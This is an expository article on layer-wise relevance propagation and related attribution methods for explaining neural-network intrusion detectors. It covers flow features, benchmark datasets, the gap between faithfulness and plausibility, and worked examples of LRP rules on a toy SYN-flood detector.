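# Relevance propagation for explaining deep traffic detectors, and how faithful the explanations are

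## What traffic detectors take in and what an explanation claims

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a trained neural network. It starts from that output and works backwards, layer by layer, dividing its value among the inputs until each input has a score for its part in the result. Researchers have applied LRP and related methods to detectors, which are neural networks that flag or classify traffic. A detector can mark a connection as an attack without giving a reason, and the analyst who receives the alarm still has to decide whether to block a machine, open an investigation or move on. The scores look like a reason, but it is hard to test whether they match what the network computed.

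Traffic here means data crossing a computer network. One later section covers road traffic and detectors that find vehicles and signs in camera images.

### Three forms of input

Most detectors work on flows. A flow consists of the packets that two endpoints exchange in one connection. *Deep Learning for Encrypted Traffic Classification* (Rezaei and Liu, 2018) identifies a flow by five values: source address, destination address, source port, destination port and protocol. A detector can receive the flow as a row of statistics, a sequence of packets or raw bytes.

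Flow statistics summarize a whole connection in one row of a table. CICFlowMeter, a widely used program, produces more than 80 columns. The list in the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS* includes the duration, the number of packets in each direction, the largest, smallest and average packet size, the gaps between packets, and counts of TCP flags (control bits that open, close or steer a connection). The direction of the first packet counts as forward. A TCP flow normally ends when the connection closes. UDP has no closing signal, so a UDP flow ends at a timeout, such as 600 seconds. The row is therefore complete only after the flow ends, and Rezaei and Liu consider such features suitable only for offline work.

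A packet sequence keeps the order of events. *Traffic-CBM* (Jin, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes each packet by seven values: its length, the time since the previous packet, direction, TCP flags, payload length, header length and TCP window size (how much data the packet's sender is ready to accept). Short flows are padded, and a mask marks which positions hold real packets. A detector often needs only the beginning of the flow; Rezaei and Liu report reasonable accuracy from the first 20 packets or fewer.

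Byte-level detectors take raw bytes as input instead of hand-made features. One early model described by Rezaei and Liu takes the first 784 bytes, and Jin and colleagues use a fixed window from each of the first five packets. Encryption hides the meaning of the payload, but some text remains readable, for instance in the handshake that opens a connection under the TLS 1.2 encryption protocol.

The choice of input limits what an explanation can refer to. If the input is flow statistics, a high score might go to "largest backward packet", which an analyst understands at once. If it is a sequence, the score might go to the gap before the fourth packet. If it is bytes, the score might go to position 23, which someone must trace back to a header field. A position inside an encrypted payload may not correspond to any identifiable field.

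### The networks behind the verdict

In a fully connected network, each unit takes a weighted sum of every unit in the layer below and passes it through a non-linear function. Rezaei and Liu found that this design was rarely used for traffic classification, and associated it with high complexity and low accuracy in that task. It remains common for intrusion detection on flow tables, whose columns have no meaningful order that a more specialised design could exploit. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) uses a fully connected network as the deep detector in its audit of explanation methods.

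Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in the input, which suits bytes and packet series. The 784-byte model has two convolutional layers, two pooling layers that shrink their output, and two fully connected layers. Recurrent networks read packets in order and carry information from earlier packets forward. Some designs combine the two, using convolutional layers to read the contents of the first 6 to 30 packets and recurrent layers to follow the sequence.

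An autoencoder compresses its input through a narrow layer and is trained to reconstruct the original from it. A classifier can take the narrow layer's output as its input. An autoencoder that has learned only ordinary traffic can also act as a detector, raising an alarm when the reconstructed flow differs too much from the original. The number to explain is then the reconstruction error, which doesn't belong to any attack class. Transformers, the newest family, compare each element of the input with the others and learn how much weight to give each comparison. Jin and colleagues name ET-BERT and TrafficFormer among the transformers that work directly on packet content.

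### Four benchmark datasets

Most experiments on explaining intrusion detectors draw on a few public datasets, and El-Mahmoud and colleagues use the four most familiar.

- **NSL-KDD** is a cleaned version of data from a 1999 competition. The University of New Brunswick describes how the original's many duplicate records biased learning towards frequent attacks, and concedes that the newer version may still represent real networks imperfectly.
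- **CIC-IDS-2017** covers five working days in July 2017, the first of them free of attacks. According to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)*, the harmless background traffic imitates the behaviour of 25 users.
- **UNSW-NB15** comes from UNSW, an Australian university, which generated the traffic on a testbed with a commercial tool, IXIA PerfectStorm. It has nine attack types and 49 features, counting the class label.
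- **CSE-CIC-IDS2018** repeats the 2017 approach on a larger scale in Amazon's cloud, with 50 attacking machines against 420 machines and 30 servers, and seven attack scenarios.

The attacks in all four are staged, and the datasets have known faults, some of which later serve as tests of explanations.

### How a flow record differs from an image

Explanation methods such as LRP were developed on images. Any grid of pixel values is a valid image, even if it looks like noise, but a row of flow statistics is much more constrained. El-Mahmoud and colleagues sort the constraints into rules about permitted values, order, protocol and derived columns.

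The protocol is usually one-hot encoded, with one column each for TCP, UDP and ICMP. The column that applies holds a 1 and the others hold 0. An all-zero reference, which some explanation methods compare the flow with, therefore represents a connection that has no protocol. A record halfway between a TCP flow and a UDP flow has 0.5 in both of those columns, which no real flow has.

Some fields, such as the push and urgent flags, exist only for TCP. CICFlowMeter writes 0 for these flags in a UDP flow, so a 0 can mean either that a TCP sender left the flag unset or that the flag could not have existed. Many pipelines also rescale each column to run from 0 to 1, so 0 stands for the smallest value in the data used to set the scale. For a column such as duration, that may be close to "nothing happened", but for others it is just an unusual value.

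Other columns are calculated from the same packets. A flow with packets of 60, 60 and 1,500 bytes has a minimum of 60, a mean of 540 and a maximum of 1,500. Changing only the maximum to 400 makes the mean exceed the maximum. No set of packets could produce that row, although each number in it is ordinary. Explanation methods and the tests that judge them routinely create such rows. Columns can also depend on other connections. IEEE's *nsl kdd* page describes features that summarise recent connections to the same host or service, counted over either two seconds or the hundred most recent connections. Editing a single flow could not by itself change those features.

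Because so many columns summarise the same packets, they are also strongly correlated, so it is unclear what it means for one of them to matter. The CICFlowMeter list, for example, has both a mean packet length and an average packet size. If a detector reads only the mean length, changing the average size doesn't change the score, so the average size deserves no credit. But someone who knows only the average size can still guess the score well, because the average size nearly determines the mean length. By this standard, it deserves a good deal of credit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that these two ways of defining an absent feature agree only when the features are independent of one another, and flow statistics are far from independent.

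### What an attribution is

An attribution is a signed number given to each input to state its part in one output score. For a flow with *d* inputs and a detector that returns the score *f(x)*, an explanation method returns *d* numbers, φ₁ to φ_d. Many methods measure them against a baseline, a reference input *x′* such as all zeros or a typical benign flow, and require the numbers to account for the whole difference:

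φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = *f(x)* − *f(x′)*

The score is usually the network's output for one class before the softmax, the last step, which converts class scores into probabilities that add up to one. After the softmax, each class's probability depends on the scores of all the classes, so the probability of "botnet" can rise just because the score for "benign" fell.

Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution from related ideas that often go by the same name. Explanation is broader, and also covers similar past cases or a statement of what would have changed the verdict. Interpretability is a property of a model, the extent to which a person can predict or audit it from its structure. They also warn against reading attributions as causal effects. For example, an attacker who pads every packet changes the mean and maximum packet size, the byte count and the byte rate together, so a defender cannot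 predict the detector's response from a score for the maximum alone, however accurate that score is.

### An explanation that looks right and is wrong

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that people tend to conflate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. An explanation may have either without the other, and they argue that a convincing but unfaithful one may be the worst case.

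Heartbleed is a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that makes a server send back pieces of its memory in response to a malformed request. In the CIC-IDS-2017 dataset, the attack appears only in one twenty-minute window, on port 444. A hypothetical detector trained on this dataset might learn to raise the Heartbleed alarm for any flow to port 444 and use no other feature. When it flags one of the attack flows, an explanation method might attribute the alarm almost entirely to the large volume of data coming back from the server. An analyst who knows Heartbleed would find this convincing, since the attack does make servers leak data, but the explanation is false because the detector uses only the port. It would miss the same attack on port 443, where encrypted web servers normally listen, and would raise the alarm for a harmless service on port 444.

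In this case the port is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but is unrelated to the attack. A faithful explanation would have shown that the detector relied on the port, but it would have looked worse to the analyst.

An explanation can also be stable without being faithful. Stability means that the explanation comes out the same when someone repeats it or changes the input slightly. El-Mahmoud and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT picked identical top features for their deep detector on every repeat, as expected of a fixed calculation. But when the same study replaced the top-ranked features with average values, the correlation between the size of the attributions and the resulting fall in score averaged only 0.57 and 0.51 for the two methods in the standard set-up.

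How useful an explanation is depends on the reader and the task. In the Heartbleed case, learning that the detector relied entirely on the port would help the engineer who maintains it much more than the analyst reviewing alarms. El-Mahmoud and colleagues treat model alignment, stability, agreement between methods and predictive value after pruning as separate kinds of evidence, and they leave questions about analysts' trust and decisions to studies with people.

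### Faithful to which interventions?

"The model's actual reasoning" is not something that anyone can look up. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, researchers rely on indirect measures that rest on different assumptions, and the verdicts vary from task to task and model to model. A definition from August 2026 makes the assumptions explicit. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an attribution faithful with respect to a particular model, a family of interventions and a tolerance, provided that it meets two conditions:

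1. **Agreement.** The attribution predicts how the output changes under each intervention in the family. If the predicted change is *P* and the observed change is *O*, then |*O* − *P*| must not exceed the tolerance.
2. **Validity.** Training has prepared the model for those interventions, either by including the altered inputs or by explicitly regularising the model's response to them.

The definition comes from work on language models but does not depend on language. An intervention on a traffic detector might replace one column with its average, blank out a packet, or edit a unit inside the network. Editing inner units is relevant to LRP because LRP scores them as well as inputs.

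The family of replacements has to be named because an attribution can be faithful for one family and not for another on the same flow. Suppose the Heartbleed detector instead gave a score of 4 if the port was 444 or the server's reply was oversized, and 0 otherwise. The flow has both features, so replacing either one leaves the score at 4, while replacing both lowers it to 0. An additive attribution that gives *a* to the port and *b* to the reply predicts falls of *a*, *b* and *a* + *b* for these three replacements. To match the single replacements, *a* and *b* must both be 0, but to match the joint replacement they must add up to 4. An even split of 2 and 2 is right for the joint replacement and wrong by 2 for each single one. Giving 4/3 to each feature makes the largest error as small as possible, at 4/3, because the three errors always add up to at least 4.

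LIME perturbs an input many times and fits a simple model to the detector's responses. On real detectors, El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared standard LIME with a version whose perturbed flows respect protocol rules, and scored both by replacing top-ranked features with averages. The resulting correlation changed sign in 5 of 12 comparisons, including all four that involved the deep detector. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the deep detector's correlation went from 0.49 to −0.30. The rule-respecting version changed both the sampling and the repair of perturbed flows, so the study doesn't show which change was responsible. Still, an explanation fitted to one set of altered flows evidently need not predict the effect of another set, so a claim that LIME is faithful on a detector is incomplete unless it specifies how the flows were altered.

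Validity is the harder condition to satisfy. If a network was not trained on anything like the altered input, its response depends both on the missing feature and on how it happens to handle unfamiliar data. Madsen and colleagues conclude that methods applied after ordinary training don't guarantee faithful explanations, though they accept that each could be faithful in principle. They work at Guide Labs, which built a language model to satisfy its own definition, so they have an interest in a strict standard. The difficulty is still real. The obvious way to detect the shortcut is to change the Heartbleed flow's port from 444 to 443. Both ports are ordinary values, but CIC-IDS-2017 contains no Heartbleed attack on port 443.

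Few traffic detectors have been trained on inputs with missing columns. Some byte-level models come closer. Jin and colleagues optionally pretrain their encoders to fill in masked bytes and packets, although the classifier they train afterwards may not have been trained on masked inputs. A flow-table detector could learn in the same way from rows with randomly masked columns. That would make masking a valid intervention for it, but would not establish how it responds when someone changes a flow's protocol from TCP to UDP.

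## How layer-wise relevance propagation works

Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015, in a paper on explaining image classifiers pixel by pixel. The method runs the detector once, keeps the value of every unit, and then works backwards from the output score, without altering the flow or fitting a second model to the detector. Samek, Arras and colleagues write in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that LRP takes about as much computation as one backward pass, so a graphics processor can compute hundreds of explanations a second. However, LRP requires access to the network's weights and a suitable rule for every type of layer.

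### The basic rule

A linear detector's score is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, so input *i* contributes exactly *wᵢxᵢ*, and no special method is needed to explain the score. An input contributes only if its value and its weight are both nonzero. LRP extends this to deep networks by treating each unit as a small linear model.

Take a unit *k* that adds up contributions from the units below it. Unit *j* has the value *aⱼ* and connects to *k* through the weight *wⱼₖ*, so it contributes *zⱼₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ*. Leaving constants aside for now, the contributions add up to *zₖ*. If *k* has relevance *Rₖ*, the basic rule sends *j* the same fraction of *Rₖ* that *j* supplied of *zₖ*. Unit *j* then sums what it receives from every unit above:

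Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ

The pass starts with the output score, normally taken before the softmax. Most networks in this literature use ReLU units, which output their sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Relevance passes through the ReLU step unchanged. A unit that outputs 0 contributes nothing to the layer above, so it has no relevance to pass on.

Relevance is conserved because the fractions *zⱼₖ / zₖ* add up to 1 over all the units *j* that feed *k*, so *k* passes down exactly *Rₖ*. Summing over every unit in the layer shows that the total relevance is the same one layer down. Repeating this step down to the input shows that the input relevances add up to the output score.

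A toy detector makes this concrete. It looks for SYN floods, in which an attacker sends a target huge numbers of SYN packets, the packets that ask to open a TCP connection. It has three inputs, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and for one flow they are:

- SYN-packet rate, x₁ = 1
- mean packet length, x₂ = 0.5
- duration, x₃ = 0.5

Two hidden units and one output then give:

- h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂) = 1
- h₂ = ReLU(2x₂ + 2x₃) = 2
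- attack score = 3h₁ − h₂ = 1

The score of 1 is the sum of +3 from h₁ and −2 from h₂, so these are the two units' relevances. Inside h₁, the SYN rate contributed 2 and packet length −1, for a total of 1, so the relevance of 3 splits into 6 for the SYN rate and −3 for packet length. Inside h₂, packet length and duration each contributed 1, so each receives half of −2. The final relevances are 6 for the SYN rate, −4 for packet length and −1 for duration, which add up to the score of 1.

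An analyst would conclude that the SYN rate caused the alarm, while the packet length and, to a lesser extent, the duration counted against it. The individual numbers are much larger than the score because they largely cancel. The SYN rate's 6 is its share of the present score, and removing the SYN packets could lower the score by a different amount. In ReLU networks, this rule gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient, a simpler method that the next section covers.

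### Changing how the relevance splits

The basic rule becomes erratic when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives 2 and −1.99, its total is 0.01, and the rule multiplies its relevance by 200 for one input and by −199 for the other. The **epsilon rule** adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as the total:

Rⱼ = Σₖ zⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε · sign(zₖ)) · Rₖ

The constant ε absorbs some relevance, most of all at units with weak or contradictory inputs. Practical values are small; Samek and colleagues use 0.001 in one experiment. Setting ε = 1 in the toy detector exaggerates the effect. The output's denominator rises from 1 to 2, so h₁ receives 1.5 instead of 3 and h₂ receives −1 instead of −2. The hidden layer absorbs more, leaving the inputs with about (1.5, −1.08, −0.33). Their order and signs are unchanged, but they add up to only about 0.08. More than nine-tenths of the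 score has been absorbed, so these relevances can't explain the whole alarm.

The **gamma rule** instead gives extra weight to positive connections. With *w⁺* standing for a weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise, it is:

Rⱼ = Σₖ aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) / Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺) · Rₖ

With γ = 1, the toy detector's inputs receive (2, −0.75, −0.25). An analyst can still see which columns counted against the alarm, but the large values that cancelled each other are now smaller. Raising γ further shrinks the negative values towards zero.

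The **alpha-beta rule** divides the positive and negative contributions separately. Let *zⱼₖ⁺* be a contribution if it is positive and *zⱼₖ⁻* if it is negative, and let *zₖ⁺* and *zₖ⁻* be the corresponding totals for unit *k*:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (α · zⱼₖ⁺ / zₖ⁺ − β · zⱼₖ⁻ / zₖ⁻) · Rₖ, with α − β = 1

Some authors write a plus sign before β and require α + β = 1, which is the same rule with the sign of β reversed. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) favours α = 2 and β = 1, partly because this choice gives "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps". This reason concerns the plausibility of the explanations and is little evidence of their faithfulness.

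Alpha-beta can also fail to conserve relevance, as the toy detector shows. With α = 2 and β = 1, h₁ receives 2 and h₂ receives −1. The 2 at h₁ becomes 4 for the SYN rate and −2 for the packet length, which correctly add up to 2. But h₂ has only positive contributions, so its negative term is undefined. The usual implementation drops that term and still multiplies the positive one by 2, so h₂ passes on −2 instead of −1. The inputs end up with (4, −3, −1), which add up to 0 even though the alarm's score is 1.

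Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, point out that the rule depends on an unstated assumption that every unit receives contributions of both signs. When only one sign is present, they assign all of the unit's relevance to the contributions of that sign, so h₂ passes −0.5 to each of its inputs and the result is (4, −2.5, −0.5). An analyst using the classical version would overstate the evidence against the alarm and could detect the error only by adding up the column.

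Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the **positive-only rule**, also known as z-plus:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ⁺ / zₖ⁺) · Rₖ

Only h₁ raised the score and only the SYN rate raised h₁, so the result is (1, 0, 0). This is the tidiest explanation of all, but it would not show an analyst that anything in the flow counted against an attack. Samek, Arras and colleagues recommend the rule as a first choice for an unfamiliar ReLU network because it has no setting to tune. Later tests found that its explanations depend little on the network's later layers.

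### Rules for the input layer

The gamma and positive-only rules rely on the fact that hidden ReLU units never have negative values. Inputs can be negative, for example when an engineer standardises each column by subtracting its mean, so two other rules handle the first layer, where relevance reaches the input columns.

The **w-squared rule** divides relevance by the squares of the weights:

Rⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ² / Σᵢ wᵢₖ² · Rₖ

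This rule suits inputs that can take any value, but its formula does not contain the input. In the toy detector, h₁ has weights of 2 and −2, so the SYN rate and the packet length always share its relevance equally. With the positive-only rule above, the result is (0.5, 0.5, 0). Another flow, with a SYN rate of 0.5 and a packet length of 0, also gives h₁ = 1 and gets the same equal split, although its packet length contributed nothing. The flow's values affect only how much relevance reaches each hidden unit. The last step splits that relevance according to the detector's weights alone, so an analyst can't use that step to see what was unusual about a particular flow.

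The **bounded-input rule**, or z-B, uses the known range of each input. If column *j* runs from *lⱼ* to *uⱼ*, and *w⁻* is a weight if it is negative and 0 otherwise, then:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (xⱼwⱼₖ − lⱼwⱼₖ⁺ − uⱼwⱼₖ⁻) / Σᵢ (xᵢwᵢₖ − lᵢwᵢₖ⁺ − uᵢwᵢₖ⁻) · Rₖ

The rule measures each input from the end of its range that would have lowered the unit's output most. For h₁, the SYN rate of 1 is 1 above its minimum, which contributes 2. The packet length of 0.5 is 0.5 below its maximum, which contributes 1. The relevances are therefore about (0.67, 0.33, 0). The positive relevance for packet length now means that longer packets could have suppressed the alarm more, but an analyst could easily read it as a sign that the packets' length looked like an attack.

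Many flow statistics lack the natural limits that pixels have. If the limits come from training data, a later flow can exceed them, and its relevance shares can then turn negative where the rule should produce only positive ones.

| Rule | SYN rate | Packet length | Duration | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | −4 | −1 | 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 1.5 | −1.08 | −0.33 | 0.08 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 2 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 1 |
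| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 4 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| The same, repaired | 4 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Positive-only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positive-only, then w-squared | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Positive-only, then bounded-input | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |

Every row is an explanation of the same alarm from the same detector. The packet length counts strongly against the alarm in some rows, not at all in one, and in favour of it in two. Most of the rows conserve the score exactly, so we can't use conservation to decide which of them to believe.

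### Why practitioners mix the rules

Early work applied one rule to the whole network. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, describe how researchers gradually moved to a composite, with different rules at different depths:

- **Near the output,** in fully connected layers, the epsilon rule with a small ε, or the basic rule.
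- **In the convolutional layers below,** the alpha-beta rule, usually with α = 1 or 2.
- **At the input,** the bounded-input rule or a "flat" rule that spreads relevance evenly over everything a unit can see.

The basic rule produces noisy maps when it is used throughout a deep network, because the gradients it depends on change abruptly from one input to the next. The alpha-beta rule produces smoother maps, but they look much the same whichever class the user asks about. The composite uses the basic or epsilon rule in the layers that separate the classes, and the alpha-beta rule in long stacks of convolutional layers.

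Kohlbrenner and colleagues compared composites with uniform rules on photographs, measuring the share of positive relevance that fell inside a box around the object. They first checked that covering the object lowered the class score more than covering the background did. Composites located objects better than uniform rules. However, the measure needs someone to draw the box, and a flow record has no equivalent marking of the columns that made it an attack.

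The recipe cannot be applied to traffic detectors unchanged. A flow-table detector with a few fully connected layers has no convolutional layers for the alpha-beta rule, and the flat rule would give every column the same relevance because each first-layer unit takes all the columns as input. Samek, Arras and colleagues report that the epsilon rule worked well on a convolutional text classifier, while the positive-only rule worked best on the image-processing part of a model that answers questions about pictures.

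The positive-only rule also causes a problem in the many traffic detectors that output a single score, positive for attacks and negative for benign flows. A benign flow starts the backward pass with negative relevance, which the rule then sends to the units that pushed the score up. Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn that this can flip the sign of every relevance in the network. An analyst asking why the detector passed a flow would see the most attack-like columns listed as evidence that the flow was benign.

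Other layers need their own rules. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest of several values, and LRP assigns all the relevance to that value. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's values using averages from training, and practitioners merge it with the neighbouring linear layer before running LRP.

### The deep Taylor reading

The rules were originally heuristics. Deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues published in 2017, gives many of them a common mathematical basis. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point by taking the function's value there and adding, for each input, the slope multiplied by the input's distance from the reference. If the function is 0 at the reference, these products divide its value among the inputs.

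Taylor expansion works badly on a whole deep network because the slopes change too often and many of the possible reference points look nothing like real data. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one unit at a time. It assumes that the relevance of unit *k* equals its value times a constant, *Rₖ = aₖcₖ*. It then looks for a reference point where the unit's value is close to 0, and the choice of that point determines the propagation rule.

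For h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂) in the toy detector, three references give three familiar rules:

1. **Shrink both inputs to zero.** The SYN rate moves by 1 at a slope of 2, and the packet length moves by 0.5 at a slope of −2. The contributions are 2 and −1, as in the basic rule.
2. **Shrink both inputs only halfway.** The contributions are 1 and −0.5. The unit still has the value 0.5 at this reference, and the inputs get no credit for that part. This is the epsilon rule with ε = 1.
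3. **Lower only the inputs that raise the unit.** The unit reaches 0 when the SYN rate falls to 0.5 and the packet length stays where it was. The SYN rate accounts for the whole change, as in the positive-only rule.

The bounded-input rule is derived from a search that keeps every input within its range, and the w-squared rule from a search that doesn't restrict the inputs. The alpha-beta rule can be derived this way only when α = 1 and β = 0.

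The reading treats the factor *cₖ* as approximately constant, although it depends on the same values that the expansion varies. The 2016 paper argues that this dependence is weak because two nested sums dilute it, which is plausible in a wide network but less so in a toy network with two hidden units.

At the input layer, the reference may also be a flow that could not occur in real traffic, because the columns can each be within range but inconsistent with one another.

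### Where the biases' share goes

Most units also add a constant, the bias, which doesn't come from any input. In the usual formulas, the bias is included in *zₖ* and receives a share of the relevance. Suppose a bias of 1 replaced the duration term in h₂, so that h₂ = ReLU(2x₂ + 1). The hidden values and the score would stay the same, but the −1 that went to duration would now go to the bias. The remaining inputs would have relevances of 6 and −4, which add up to 2, although the score is 1.

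Biases can absorb most of the score. Gibaru and Nyiri measured their share on 200 photographs with VGG-16, a standard image classifier, and found 92% under the basic rule, 32% under the repaired alpha-beta rule and 16% under the positive-only rule. All three rules conserved the total almost perfectly once the biases were included. A claim that LRP "accounts for the whole output" may therefore be true only when the biases are counted, and quite wrong for the columns the analyst sees.

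When a flow table is standardised, an exactly average flow becomes a row of zeros. Every first-layer contribution is then zero, so the detector's score comes only from its biases, and the basic rule gives every column a relevance of 0. The rule also gives a relevance of 0 to any single column whose value is 0, such as a flag that an attacker did not set, even if the missing flag is a sign of the attack.

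### Gates in recurrent networks

LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network, multiply values together as well as adding them. A *gate*, a value between 0 and 1, multiplies a *signal* to control how much of it the network stores or passes on. The basic rule covers sums, so it does not determine how to divide the relevance of a product.

Samek, Arras and colleagues compare three rules for dividing relevance between a gate and the signal it multiplies: give it all to the signal, split it equally, or split it in proportion to the two values. The proportional rule can inflate relevance when the signal is negative. For example, a gate of 0.5 and a signal of −0.4 sum to 0.1, so one unit of relevance becomes 5 for the gate and −4 for the signal. In simulations and language tasks, giving all the relevance to the signal clearly worked best on standard LSTMs, although other rules can work better on modified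 designs. The signal-only rule can also be interpreted as a deep Taylor decomposition around a reference point where the signal is zero and the gate is unchanged.

The choice affects which packets an analyst sees. If an early handshake packet opens a gate and a later packet supplies the signal, the later packet receives all the relevance passing through that product, and the handshake packet receives none, even if it was essential to the detector's decision.

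### Attention

Transformers have the same problem on a larger scale. An attention layer takes a weighted average of information from every position in the input, using weights that themselves depend on the input. Layer normalisation, which rescales each position by its own mean and spread, also breaks conservation.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) distinguishes two approaches to propagating relevance through attention. The first keeps the attention weights and normalisation statistics fixed as computed for the input, and sends relevance only through the values that the weights average. If two packets carry equal values and have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, they get 80% and 20% of the relevance. This doesn't explain why the first packet attracted so much attention. The second, AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024), also sends relevance back through the calculation of the weights, so in principle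 it can credit a packet that mainly directed attention elsewhere.

Later methods take different approaches. DAVE, a 2026 method for image transformers, again uses frozen weights and averages over transformed copies of the input to remove grid-like artefacts. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VTRACE, which drops the LRP rules and instead adds up every direct and indirect path between the tokens of a model that reasons about images. On one benchmark, Yuan and colleagues deleted image patches in order of importance and measured how much of the model's original answer survived. VTRACE scored 0.352 and AttnLRP 0.384, where lower is better. However, VTRACE's own developers ran the comparison, and the scores are little evidence of how either method would perform on a transformer that reads packet bytes.

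### Explaining a reconstruction error

For an autoencoder that detects anomalies, the number to explain is the reconstruction error, often the sum of the squared differences between each column and its reconstruction. Even without LRP, each column's term in that sum shows how badly the network reconstructed it, but the cause may be a different column. For example, an unusual duration can distort the compressed code and so spoil the reconstruction of an ordinary packet count.

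An analyst can look for the cause by starting LRP from the reconstruction error instead of a class score. The input then affects the error both through the network and through the direct comparison at the end. Suppose a column has the value 0.9 and the network reconstructs it as 0.4. The difference is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25. Applied to the difference, the basic rule splits this 0.25 into 0.45 for the original value and −0.20 for the reconstruction. The 0.45 stays with the column, while the −0.20 is propagated back through the decoder and encoder and may end up on any column.

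A simpler version places the whole 0.25 on the reconstructed value and sends all of it back through the network. This conserves the total but leaves out the direct route. It is also fragile when the network rebuilds a high value as almost 0, a case that matters for detection, because the rule then divides by a number close to 0. Two papers could both report "LRP on the reconstruction error" but have explained different quantities.

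### Deriving the rules from one principle

Two papers from 2026 propose a single principle to replace the collection of rules. Gibaru and Nyiri treat relevance as a flow through the network, in which every hidden unit must pass on as much as it receives. Among the flows that satisfy this constraint, they look for the one whose splits differ least from a chosen *reference*, a set of proportions taken from the forward pass. They measure the difference by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another.

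The problem always has exactly one solution, which is the basic rule if the reference is the signed contributions and the positive-only rule if it is only the positive ones. Every solution must satisfy conservation, and this requirement led to the repair for alpha-beta. The framework also covers networks whose output jumps, such as those that send each input to one of several specialised subnetworks.

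The reference is still a choice, and the result depends almost entirely on it. The flow that minimizes the difference copies the reference's proportions, so the minimum difference is always zero. The theorem therefore describes the known rules more than it justifies them, and Gibaru and Nyiri say that it doesn't determine which reference to use or guarantee faithfulness. Their experiment supports this. When they blurred image patches in order of relevance, the basic rule scored 0.053 and the positive-only rule 0.431, with random scores at about 0, although both rules conserved the output to within about one part in a million.

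Comparing whole flows instead of the splits at each unit gives a new rule that balances all the layers together. This rule took 22 seconds per image, against 0.16 for the positive-only rule, and scored lower, at 0.329. Rescaling a hidden unit can also change the rule's explanations, even when the detector's behaviour stays exactly the same.

*Playing the Network Backward* treats the backward pass as a two-player game. Play starts at the output and moves down through the network. At each unit, a player either stops or chooses a unit below, and the turn passes to the opponent when the weight is negative. The relevance of an input depends on how much weighted play reaches it on each player's turn. One version of the game reproduces gradients, and another reproduces the whole alpha-beta family on ReLU networks, including the settings that deep Taylor decomposition does not explain.

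In the alpha-beta version, a temperature setting controls how widely the players spread their choices. At a temperature of 1, they choose each lower unit in proportion to its contribution, as LRP does, so two contributions in a 3 to 1 ratio get 75% and 25% of the choices. At a temperature of 0.5, the split becomes 90% and 10%. The stabiliser ε acts as an extra exit from the game, which explains why the most relevance is lost at units with weak inputs.

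The choice of game, temperature and weights for the two signs remains open. The paper calls its results "representation theorems, not mechanistic inevitabilities", and for transformers they hold only with the attention pattern and normalisation statistics frozen. The settings mattered in its experiment on an image transformer. When the game was tuned to place relevance on the object, it put 71% there, compared with 64% for AttnLRP. But AttnLRP did better in a test that removed the highest-ranked pixels, scoring 6.43 against the game's 7.48 (lower is better). Retuning the game for pixel removal improved its score to 6.78, which was still worse than AttnLRP's.

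## Other attribution methods and what has been proved about them

The eight LRP results for a single SYN-flood alarm came from eight ways of splitting relevance. Most other attribution methods first define a quantity, such as the slope of the score or the average effect of adding a column, and then compute it. An analyst can therefore say what each number measures, although different definitions still give different numbers for the same alarm.

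The toy detector's attack score is *f(x)* = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂) − ReLU(2x₂ + 2x₃). The flow to explain has a SYN rate of 1, a packet length of 0.5 and a duration of 0.5, so its score is 1.

### Slopes

The plain gradient is the slope of the score in each column:

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient measures how fast the score changes when one column changes and the others stay fixed. Both hidden units of the toy detector are on for this flow, so the score near it is 6x₁ − 8x₂ − 2x₃, and the gradient is (6, −8, −2). Packet length has the steepest slope, and raising it by 0.01 lowers the score by 0.08.

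Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the column's value:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

This gives (6, −4, −1), and the SYN rate now ranks first. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call the plain gradient a local attribution because it describes the effect of tiny changes around the input. They call the product a global attribution because it describes what each value contributes compared with its absence. An attacker looking for the smallest edit that stops the alarm needs the gradient, while an analyst who wants to know what made up the score needs the product or something like it.

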